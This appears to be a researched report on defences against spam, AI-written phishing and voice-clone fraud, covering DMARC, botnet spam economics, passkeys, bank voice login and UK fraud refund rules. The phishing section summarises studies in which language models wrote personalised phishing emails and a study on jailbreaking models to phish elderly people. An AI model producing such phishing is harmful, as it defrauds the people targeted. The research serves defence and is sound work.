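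SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the reader never sees, so a fraudster could send mail from a properly configured domain of their own and still put a bank's domain in the "From" line. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. The bank can also publish an instruction to deliver messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

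DMARCguard, a company blog, estimates that about 58% of domains with a DMARC record use the weakest setting, which requests no action from receivers. Even a strict setting protects only the exact domain, so a fraudster can still register a similar name and pass every check. Authentication identifies who sent a message, but the provider still needs a reputation system to decide whether to trust that sender.

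For years, senders could ignore these standards. On 3 October 2023, Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to comply, according to National Law Review's *Google Announces New Requirements for Bulk Email Senders to Gmail*. In its *Email sender guidelines*, Google asks every sender to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use both along with DMARC. Marketing emails must also let people unsubscribe with one click, which gives annoyed readers an alternative to reporting them as spam. Google calculates each sender's spam rate daily and advises keeping it below 0.1%, or one report per 1,000 messages.

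Google's rules for bulk senders took effect in February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar ones at the same time and Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to useboring's *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns that since November 2025 Google may temporarily or permanently reject messages that break the rules. As Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out, Google hadn't changed the requirements but was enforcing them more strictly.

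The blog mundo1phone (2024) reproduces Google's figures for the effect, a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. These figures measure compliance better than safety, because the count of unauthenticated mail falls whether a shop or a spammer sets up authentication correctly. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* also reports that users saw 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of a holiday season than a year earlier. That figure is a better measure of safety, though it reflects several new protections and covers only one provider.

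### How many messages it took to make a sale

Filters don't have to stop every message if they can make spam unprofitable. To find out how profitable it was, Kanich and colleagues secretly joined the Storm botnet. They ran eight of the machines that passed the criminals' orders to infected computers, and changed the links in some of the spam. People who clicked reached a harmless copy of the criminals' website, where the researchers could count visitors without taking their money.

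The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days. The results show how few messages survived each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347.6 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

Kanich and colleagues also set up test accounts at large providers. Only about one in 15,000 of the botnet's pharmacy messages to their Gmail accounts reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. If other users of these services had the same protection, most of the 28 buyers probably used email services with weaker filters. The test covered one botnet over a short period, which is too little evidence to rank the providers, but it shows that some had nearly solved the problem for their own users by 2008 while spam still paid elsewhere.

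The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Spammers commonly split the revenue with the pharmacy, so half of this might have gone to whoever sent the messages. A campaign breaks even when:

*c = q × r × m*

Here *c* is the cost of sending one message, *q* is the share of messages that reach an inbox, *r* is the share of those that lead to a sale, and *m* is the spammer's cut of each sale. For the pharmacy campaign, the right-hand side, which is the break-even cost, is about $3.93 per million messages. A spammer who paid the going rate of $80 per million would have lost about 95% of the money. If filters halved *q*, the break-even cost would fall to $1.96 per million.

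Storm's operators kept sending, so they presumably made a profit. Kanich and colleagues think the operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid little for each extra message, so their main cost would have been the wages of two or three good programmers. Extrapolating from the roughly 1.5% of the botnet they intercepted, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign could earn $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy's share. If the programmers cost $300,000 a year, filters would have to cut sales to about a sixth before Storm lost money.

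This explains why better filters can increase the amount of spam. While a campaign still makes money, a spammer whose messages fail more often can try to recover the lost sales by sending more. Once the campaign loses money, sending more only adds to the loss. The number of attempts *N* in the harm formula therefore depends partly on the success rate *s*. As defenders lower *s*, *N* may rise for years and then fall sharply once *s* drops below the break-even point.

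Spam that spread malicious software succeeded far more often than spam that sold pills. In a campaign that disguised Storm's software as an electronic postcard, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, compared with one sale per 12.4 million pharmacy messages. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying any of these rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales are a small sample. Still, the difference suggests that filters could make pill spam unprofitable long before they stopped criminals from infecting new computers.

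Email remained usable, but at considerable cost. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that American firms and consumers lost almost $20 billion a year to spam, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A working version of the paper put the loss at $100 for every dollar of profit to a spammer, a ratio three times as high as for car theft. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the costs include both the time people spend on spam that gets through and the money spent on technology to stop it. Rao and Reiley say the costs would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

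### Three banks and 95% of the trade

A spammer who gets a message into an inbox still needs a website, a supplier and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for which of these would be hardest to replace. They gathered almost a billion links from three months of spam, identified the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders.

One order for pills began with an email from a botnet. The email linked to a Russian web address whose directory server was in China, and the shop ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page ran in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan received the money. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

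Closing a spammer's website would have achieved little, because spammers could buy web addresses for under $1 each and rent servers from thousands of companies or use computers they had already infected. But they needed days or weeks to arrange a bank account that could accept card payments, and few banks knowingly accepted such business. Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software that spammers advertised.

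Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, later compared the cost of replacing each resource with the profit a spammer could expect. He argued in a set of slides (Savage, 2013) that shutting down websites would probably never work because new ones were too cheap. Losing a merchant account was more expensive because the bank could also keep the large deposit it held against refunds.

Trademark owners began placing test orders and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that received the payments. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that established accounts generally became inactive within a month of a complaint. Savage told Krebs that this needed no judge or police officer, because every purchase can be traced to the seller's account. Many sellers found another bank, but each move took time, and they sometimes lost their deposit. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep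 out test buyers, which also drove away real customers.

A spammer can't beat this defence with better writing, because it doesn't depend on recognising a message. But it works only against criminals who need card payments, so it did nothing against people who used spam to infect computers, and it would do little against a fraudster who persuades victims to send cryptocurrency.

### The spam that is left

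Graham predicted that spammers would stop sending if filters became good enough. They haven't stopped. In recent years, security companies have classed a little under half of all email as spam, though most users see very little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. At that rate, someone who was sent 100 such messages a day would see one about every ten days.

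One drawback of this protection is dependence on a few companies. Reiley and Rao argue that fighting spam is cheaper per user for large providers, and that this helped concentrate email among a few of them. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new spam campaign early and can spread the cost of its filters over all of them, while a university or small firm that runs its own server has neither advantage. Gmail now has more than 2.5 billion users. When Google changes its rules, a charity with a large mailing list has to comply or risk losing contact with many of its supporters, even if it has never sent spam.

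### Why spam was easier than other threats

Spam supports the gap view because it became a minor nuisance for most people even though anyone could send it cheaply. Spammers kept improving, so defenders had to keep adapting. But these defenders had several advantages that defenders against other threats won't always have.

Email providers receive constant feedback. Each time someone clicks "report spam", the provider gets another labelled example and can use reports from the first recipients to protect the rest. Even a slow response could help. In the Storm study, most visitors to the pharmacy arrived within a day of the message being sent, but a tenth arrived between a week and a month later. By contrast, a defender against a rare attack may have no examples to learn from until after an attack has caused harm.

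Missed spam also did little harm. A pill advertisement that gets through usually wastes a second or two of its reader's time, so providers could let millions of messages through while they improved their filters.

Email's structure also helped, because a provider can protect all its users by updating its filter once. Users don't have to install anything, so email filters have almost none of the patch gap that leaves power and water systems exposed.

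Finally, spam has to go out in bulk to make money, which makes it easier for email providers to detect. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 from one company can write to a handful of employees and leave almost no pattern for a provider to find. Success in blocking pill advertisements is therefore only weak evidence that providers can stop targeted fraud.

### A similar flood of AI-generated music

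The music streaming service Deezer now faces a problem similar to spam. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations, so they have trouble finding an audience even though they are cheap to upload.

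Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Typically, someone uploads songs and uses software to play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same share applied to the 2026 figures, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

Deezer's measures may be only part of the reason AI-generated songs attract few listeners, since most new songs by unknown human musicians also attract few. Deezer also has the advantages of a large email provider, because it sees every upload and play and can change what it shows all its users at once. As with email, it has to keep recognising new AI-generated songs as the tools for making them improve, and a musician whose work it wrongly labels as AI-generated could lose listeners.

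## Do defences against phishing hold when AI writes the messages?

A phishing message tricks someone into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or sending money, usually by posing as a person or company they trust. Criminals send some phishing in bulk, like spam, but the most costly kind targets a few chosen people. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or confidential documents. It puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint. By comparison, the average order in the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam campaign was worth about $98.

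A criminal can gain so much from one victim that it is worth researching people and writing to each of them separately. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that such tailored messages make up only 0.1% of phishing emails but play a part in 66% of data breaches. Writing them used to take skilled work, which limited their number. If AI can do that work for a few cents, criminals can send tailored messages in the same quantities as spam.

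### What AI changes in an email

Clumsy English used to make many phishing emails easy to spot, and AI can now correct it. AI also weakens filters that look for text people have already reported. For an experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed an ordinary phishing email. They tried spam from their own inboxes, but many email programs blocked it, often because someone had already reported the text or links, so they reworded the email until it got through. A language model can reword an email thousands of times and make every message different.

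Some defences check an email's sender, links and attachments rather than its wording, so they apply however well it is written. SPF, DKIM and DMARC check the sender's domain. Security software can look up a link in a list of known phishing sites, or open an attachment on an isolated machine to see what it does. In the first quarter of 2026, 78% of the email threats that Microsoft (2026) detected relied on links, so link checks still apply to most attacks.

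Defences against phishing work badly when nobody has seen the sender or the link before. Czybik and colleagues tested a German university's commercial filters on the phishing emails from their experiment, and the filters flagged one of 3,949. Many of the emails used the same sender names, so the university could easily have blocked the campaign once somebody noticed the pattern, but that would have protected only later recipients.

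Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a security company, tried to measure how much criminals use AI. They trained software to recognise AI-written text and ran it on malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could estimate the software's error rate from how often it labelled them as AI-written.

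By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages that the security company Barracuda caught. These emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than emails written by people, and some were reworded copies of each other. But they were no more urgent, which suggests that criminals were using AI to improve the wording of existing scams. The shares are probably higher now. Since they cover only emails that were caught, they don't show how many AI-written ones got through.

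Business email compromise may have changed more slowly because its first message is often short. Microsoft found that 82–84% of these frauds began with a generic line such as "Are you at your desk?" Such a line contains little for AI to improve or for a filter to detect. AI is more useful to the criminal in the conversation that follows.

### How many people click

Heiding and colleagues tested whether AI could run a whole spear-phishing attack. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target, and the information was accurate and useful for 88% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

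The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent an email written by human experts, 54% of those sent one written by AI and 56% of those sent one written by AI with a person's help. But each group had only about 25 people, so where the result was 54%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which a real criminal would have to find out.

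Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger and more realistic test on 7,741 university employees. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, read up to five pages, wrote a profile of the person, chose a plausible sender and composed an email. It used open-weight models small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

| Type of email | Employees targeted | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
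| Personalised by a security researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

AI brought no advantage in generic emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a field study at another large organisation, also found that AI and human writers did about equally well. The advantage came from personalisation, which probably raised the click rate by about three-quarters, from about 6%, among employees with public information online. Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this is probably an overstatement, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no such information, who may behave differently.

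In a phishing exercise at a university, the employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on an AI-personalised email. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift off topic, which made the emails vaguer. A better model might not have this weakness. The university had warned staff that the exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

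The security researcher's emails were more than twice as persuasive as the AI's, but cost about fifty times as much per click. Each took seven minutes to write by hand, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click, which costs nearly $15 at $30 an hour. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click.

Clicking a link in a phishing message sometimes leads to theft. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that AI-written phishing compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers.

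Defenders can also use AI to read suspicious emails. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to judge a filter by, because the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 15%. At that rate, if someone received 50 legitimate emails a day, the filter would block about seven of them.

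*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) is based on workshops with 43 experts on scams and other online harms. The experts generally expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later.

### Why training helps so little

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied this at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received fake phishing emails with ten different stories. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

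Trained employees clicked on phishing links just 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One problem was that employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, and more than half of the visits to the lessons lasted less than ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson.

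The story in the email affected whether people clicked much more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The study didn't test AI-written emails, but the result suggests that AI could help criminals by letting them cheaply try many stories and keep the ones that work.

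A small drop in the click rate also does little to protect an organisation that a single click can compromise. If each of 20 employees has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Reducing each person's chance to 8.3% only lowers this to 82%.

People may still learn to recognise familiar tricks. At the German university, 4.1% of staff clicked on a fake password reset, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two similar exercises in 2024. Czybik and colleagues think greater awareness may explain the fall, though more staff may have been on holiday. But the tailored emails fooled many more of the university's staff.

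### How a passkey defeats a persuasive email

A passkey is a way to sign in without a password. It uses a pair of matching digital keys, as DKIM does, and works only on the website it was made for. Suppose Ana creates one for her bank, whose address is bank.example:

1. Her phone creates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to the bank, keeps the private key and records that the pair belongs to bank.example.
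2. When she next signs in, the bank sends a random number. Her browser tells the phone the address of the website that is asking.
3. The phone looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it finds one, Ana unlocks it with her fingerprint, and the phone uses the private key to sign the random number.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key and lets her in. It never receives the private key.

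Suppose an email persuades Ana to visit bank-login.example, a perfect copy of the bank's site. Her browser gives the phone the copy's address, and the phone has no passkey for it. Even if the copy convinces Ana, she has no secret to type in or read out. Passing on a random number from the real bank doesn't help the criminal either, because the browser still won't let the copy use the bank's passkey.

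A code sent by text message doesn't offer the same protection. Ana can type the code into the fake page, and the criminal can enter it on the real site seconds later. Criminals can rent tools that automate this. Microsoft describes one, Tycoon2FA, as among the most widespread.

A passkey is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, so it doesn't weaken as AI becomes a better writer.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its April 2026 survey of ten countries, 75% of people had a passkey on at least one account and 49% used them regularly when available. But 57% of organisations still relied mainly on sign-in methods that phishing can defeat. Actual use was lower in the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), which covers several large online services. People used a passkey for only 26% of sign-ins to these services, although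 93% of accounts could have one.

Many accounts with a passkey still accept a password. An attacker can use a fake page to tell a user that their passkey isn't working and ask for their password, so passkeys give their full protection only when the service stops accepting passwords.

### Where attackers and losses have moved

Criminals are already looking for ways around these defences. Some email links as QR codes, which text-based filters can miss and which move the victim to a less protected phone. Microsoft counted 18.7 million such emails in March 2026, up from 7.6 million in January, although they were under 1% of the phishing it detected. In another method, the victim signs in on the genuine website but unknowingly approves a device that the criminal controls. A passkey doesn't stop this, because the website's address is correct.

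Other criminals have stopped using email and instead call their victims, sometimes with a cloned voice, or message them on workplace chat. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) quotes Microsoft figures that imply phishing on Teams, Microsoft's chat service, rose by about a third between March and June. Phishing emails fell from 8.3 billion in the first quarter to 7.6 billion in the second.

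In business email compromise, attackers don't need to sign in as the victim, because the victim makes the payment. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Most of those organisations can have received only one or two messages, too few to reveal a pattern. Microsoft could see the pattern because it protects many organisations.

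The FBI's figures can't show how much AI has contributed to the losses. IC3's analysts label a complaint as AI-related only if the person who files it mentions AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Victims usually see only the finished email and can't tell what wrote it. Complaints with this label account for $30 million, or about 1%, of the losses from business email compromise, which almost certainly understates AI's share. Even a perfect count of AI-written emails wouldn't give the marginal risk from AI, because some victims would have believed an email written by a person.

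The complaint figures are some evidence against the fear that cheap AI text would bring a flood of successful phishing. Phishing complaints to IC3 fell from about 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, to 191,561 in 2025. The true fall may be smaller, because many victims never report the crime and some may report it under another heading. Phishing was still the most common complaint in 2025, but it wasn't among the ten costliest crimes, while business email compromise was the second costliest.

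Defences have held best where they don't depend on anyone recognising a fake. Filters still catch much bulk phishing but can miss a tailored email from a new sender, and training has barely changed how often people click. Passkeys protect the accounts that require them, but an employee who has signed in securely can still pay a false invoice. To prevent that, a firm can require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

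## How have banks and phone networks responded to cheap voice cloning?

A voice clone is a computer-generated copy of a person's voice that can say things the person never said. A criminal can use one to pose as a bank customer, a company director or a relative in trouble. Calling back on a number already on file works as well against a clone as against a false invoice, because it doesn't matter how convincing the first call was. But people tend to trust a voice they know, and some banks have accepted a voice in place of a password.

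### How good a cheap clone sounds

Decades before modern AI, engineers could make one speaker sound like another. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the breakthrough to 2023, when new systems could copy an unfamiliar voice from a few seconds or minutes of audio and low-cost commercial services made cloning easy to buy. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio, less than many people have posted online, produced an 85% match to the original voice.

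In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician made the recording for $150, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). He used ElevenLabs, a company that offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

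Barrington and colleagues used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 US residents and ran two listening experiments. In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged that both were the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of the same speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

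In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

At these rates, a listener's impression is very weak evidence of whether a voice is real. Suppose a father gets a call in his son's voice and thinks it is equally likely to be real or fake. If he is as good a judge as the average listener in the experiment, the chance that the call is fake rises only to 65% when the voice sounds artificial to him and falls only to 37% when it sounds real.

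A father might do better with his own son's voice than the listeners in the experiment did, since they didn't know the speakers and heard clips that lasted only about five seconds on average. Longer clips were easier to judge. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends very well, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone who knows the speaker. But a frightened parent on a poor phone line is unlikely to listen as carefully as someone in an experiment, and clones have probably improved since.

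### Why a clone can defeat voice login

Some banks let customers prove who they are by speaking. This suited telephone banking because the customer was already on the phone and didn't need a second device (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

When a customer signs up, software turns a recording of their voice into a list of numbers called a voiceprint. On each later call, it makes a new list from the caller's voice and compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

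*similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)*

Here *u* is the stored voiceprint, *v* is the caller's, and a score of 1 is the closest possible match. Barrington and colleagues represented each voice as a list of 192 numbers and used this measure to find the most similar other voice for each speaker. These closest matches had an average similarity of only 0.6.

The bank sets a threshold and lets in any caller who scores above it. Too low a threshold lets strangers in (false matches), while too high a threshold turns away genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line (false non-matches). The invented scores below show the problem that a clone creates.

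| Caller | Similarity | Gets in at a threshold of 0.75? | Gets in at a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer on a good line | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Customer with a cold | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| Clone of the customer | 0.86 | Yes | No |
| Stranger | 0.30 | No | No |

The bank can't reject this clone without also rejecting the customer when they have a cold. If a better clone scores 0.93, no threshold can separate it from the customer. A low false match rate doesn't rule out this weakness, because the rate is usually measured with strangers who don't try to sound like the customer.

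A bank can add software to detect artificial speech, but it has to keep improving the software as clones improve. Customers can't do much to protect themselves, because they can't keep their voice secret or replace it if someone copies it, as they could with a password.

### Banks have been slow to give up voice login

In early 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own bank account. Biometric Update reported at the time that several American and European banks used voice checks to speed up telephone logins, and that some of the banks compared these checks to fingerprints. Banks had almost no adaptation buffer, because the tool Cox used was already on sale to the public.

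In March 2024, OpenAI announced that it could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, but it held back wide release of the tool and advised banks to phase out voice login. At a Federal Reserve event on 22 July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of a "significant impending fraud crisis" in banking, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ruled out voice login to government systems the same month, more than two years after Cox's demonstration. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used" (section on *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*). They still allow fingerprints and faces, but only together with a physical device such as a phone or security key, so someone who copies a fingerprint also has to steal the device.

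Private banks don't have to follow these guidelines. The consumer blog Scamicide's *Scam of the day* for 9 February 2026 complained that many banks still offered voice verification and described it as safe. Other banks have kept it but no longer rely on it alone. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes bankers working on verification to supplement voice and video checks.

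So far, British losses don't show the crisis that Altman warned of. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals stole £7.9 million by getting into customers' telephone banking accounts in 2025. This was 53% less than in 2024 and the lowest total on record. UK Finance still calls voice biometrics an effective defence, though it says the decline of telephone banking also explains part of the fall. The problem may be worse elsewhere, since ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025.

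Criminals may also find it easier to persuade customers to send them money than to get past a bank's voice check. In 2025, they tricked British customers into sending them £576.4 million, more than 70 times as much as they stole through telephone banking.

### What phone networks can check

A phone network can't easily tell whether a voice is real, but it can check where a call comes from. Caller ID has the same weakness as the "From" line in an email, because a caller can make a false number appear. American phone companies deal with this through a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the largest had to adopt by mid-2021. It works much like DKIM:

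1. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, along with a rating.
2. An A rating means that the company knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. With a B, it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. With a C, it knows only where the call entered its network.
3. The receiving company checks the signature, and can then label the call as verified, warn its customer or block the call.

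The quality of a clone doesn't affect this check, but it covers only the number. A criminal who rents a number legitimately can get an A rating and then speak in anyone's voice. Signatures can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment. The rating is also only as reliable as the company that gives it. The Biden calls displayed the number of a former state party official, yet Lingo Telecom, which put them on the network, gave them an A rating. It later paid a $1 million penalty.

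In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent to use a cloned voice in an automated call. The ruling makes it easier to punish political consultants and marketing firms, which regulators can identify and fine, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster abroad who is already breaking more serious laws.

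In Britain, mobile networks have begun sending banks real-time signals through a scheme that UK Finance calls Scams Signal. For example, a network can tell a bank that a customer is on a call while the bank sees that customer making an unusual payment. This combination suggests that someone is talking the customer through a scam, whether or not the voice is cloned.

### The call that would have stopped the Arup fraud

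In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing until a video call with convincing fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only after contacting head office.

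The same contact with head office before the first transfer would have prevented the loss. For every payment to a new account, a firm can require the employee to end the call, look up the director's number in the company's own directory and ring it. The criminals don't control the director's phone, so they would also have to take over that phone or its number, which is much harder than making a better clone.

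A second person's approval would have helped only if that person had made a separate call, since anyone who joined the video meeting would have seen the same fakes. The rule also has to apply to senior staff, even when they say a deal is secret or urgent. An employee who is afraid to question the finance chief may not make the call.

### Checking and delaying payments

Since 2020, large British banks have used a service called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. A customer who thinks they are paying their solicitor sees a warning if the account belongs to a stranger.

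Checking the payee's name against the account works well against a false invoice but less well against a cloned voice, because the caller can explain why the money should go to someone else. A caller posing as a woman's son can say he has lost his bank card and ask her to pay a friend, and the friend's name will match the account.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have good reason to suspect fraud, which gives the customer time to calm down and call someone. Under the Banking Protocol, a separate scheme, branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be the victim of a scam. UK Finance says this led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call.

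Criminals prepare their victims for these questions. In *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer*, Lloyds Bank describes callers who claim the victim's own bank is involved in the fraud and coach the victim to lie if a genuine employee asks about the payment. Holds and questions work against a perfect clone, but they can fail when the victim trusts the caller more than the bank.

### Who pays when a customer is tricked

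When a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, British banks call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Refunds used to depend largely on a voluntary code. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

The rule covers transfers between UK accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a firm as large as Arup would get nothing. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025), and it doesn't have to pay more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, The Paypers reports.

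Making the receiving bank pay for fraud losses gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Criminals need these accounts however convincing their voice clones are. Spam investigators found a similar weak point when they targeted the bank accounts behind online pharmacies.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) compared April to December 2023 with the nine months after the rule began. Losses on comparable payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Firms with the worst fraud rates before the rule improved the most, as one would expect if the rule caused much of the fall. But Frontier Economics couldn't control for everything else that changed.

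The firms' other costs, such as monitoring payments and handling claims, rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reports that Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17–29 million after these costs. The estimate leaves out the distress that victims were spared, but it also doesn't subtract fraud that the rule pushed elsewhere. Losses from international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, have grown by £39 million a year since 2023. If the rule caused all of that growth, the added losses would cancel out the financial benefit, but it probably caused only part, since criminals had other reasons to move money abroad.

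By contrast, UK Finance's own figures show that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment and left out those reported more than six months later, while UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it. UK Finance also compares 2025 with 2024, when some banks were already tightening their controls, and includes international payments and larger companies.

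Payments outside the rule explain only part of the recent increase, though. Losses rose by £92.4 million in 2025, and £76.7 million of the increase was through Faster Payments, the main payment system the rule covers. The rule seems to have reduced fraud at first but not kept it from rising again.

The refund rule has done more for victims. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered. Across all APP fraud, including cases outside the rule, they got back 65% in the first half of 2026. In the harm formula, a refund lowers *d* for the victim but not for society, because the criminal still has the money.

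The Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence for critics' prediction that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Fraud has also grown in Ireland, which had no equivalent rule in 2025. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports a rise of more than a quarter in a year.

In the United States, federal law generally requires a bank to refund an electronic transfer that a thief makes from a customer's account, but not one that the customer is tricked into making. The bank therefore loses money if a thief uses a cloned voice to get past its voice login, but the customer usually bears the whole loss if the thief uses the clone to persuade them to pay. This gives American banks less financial reason than British ones to prevent the second kind of fraud, which is probably the kind that cheap cloning helps most.

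### Has impersonation fraud grown?

According to UK Finance, losses from impersonation fell while other kinds of authorised push payment (APP) fraud grew. Impersonation losses should have risen if cheap clones had overwhelmed these defences.

| Type of fraud | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
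| Fake chief executive | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Goods that never arrive | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Fake investments | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |

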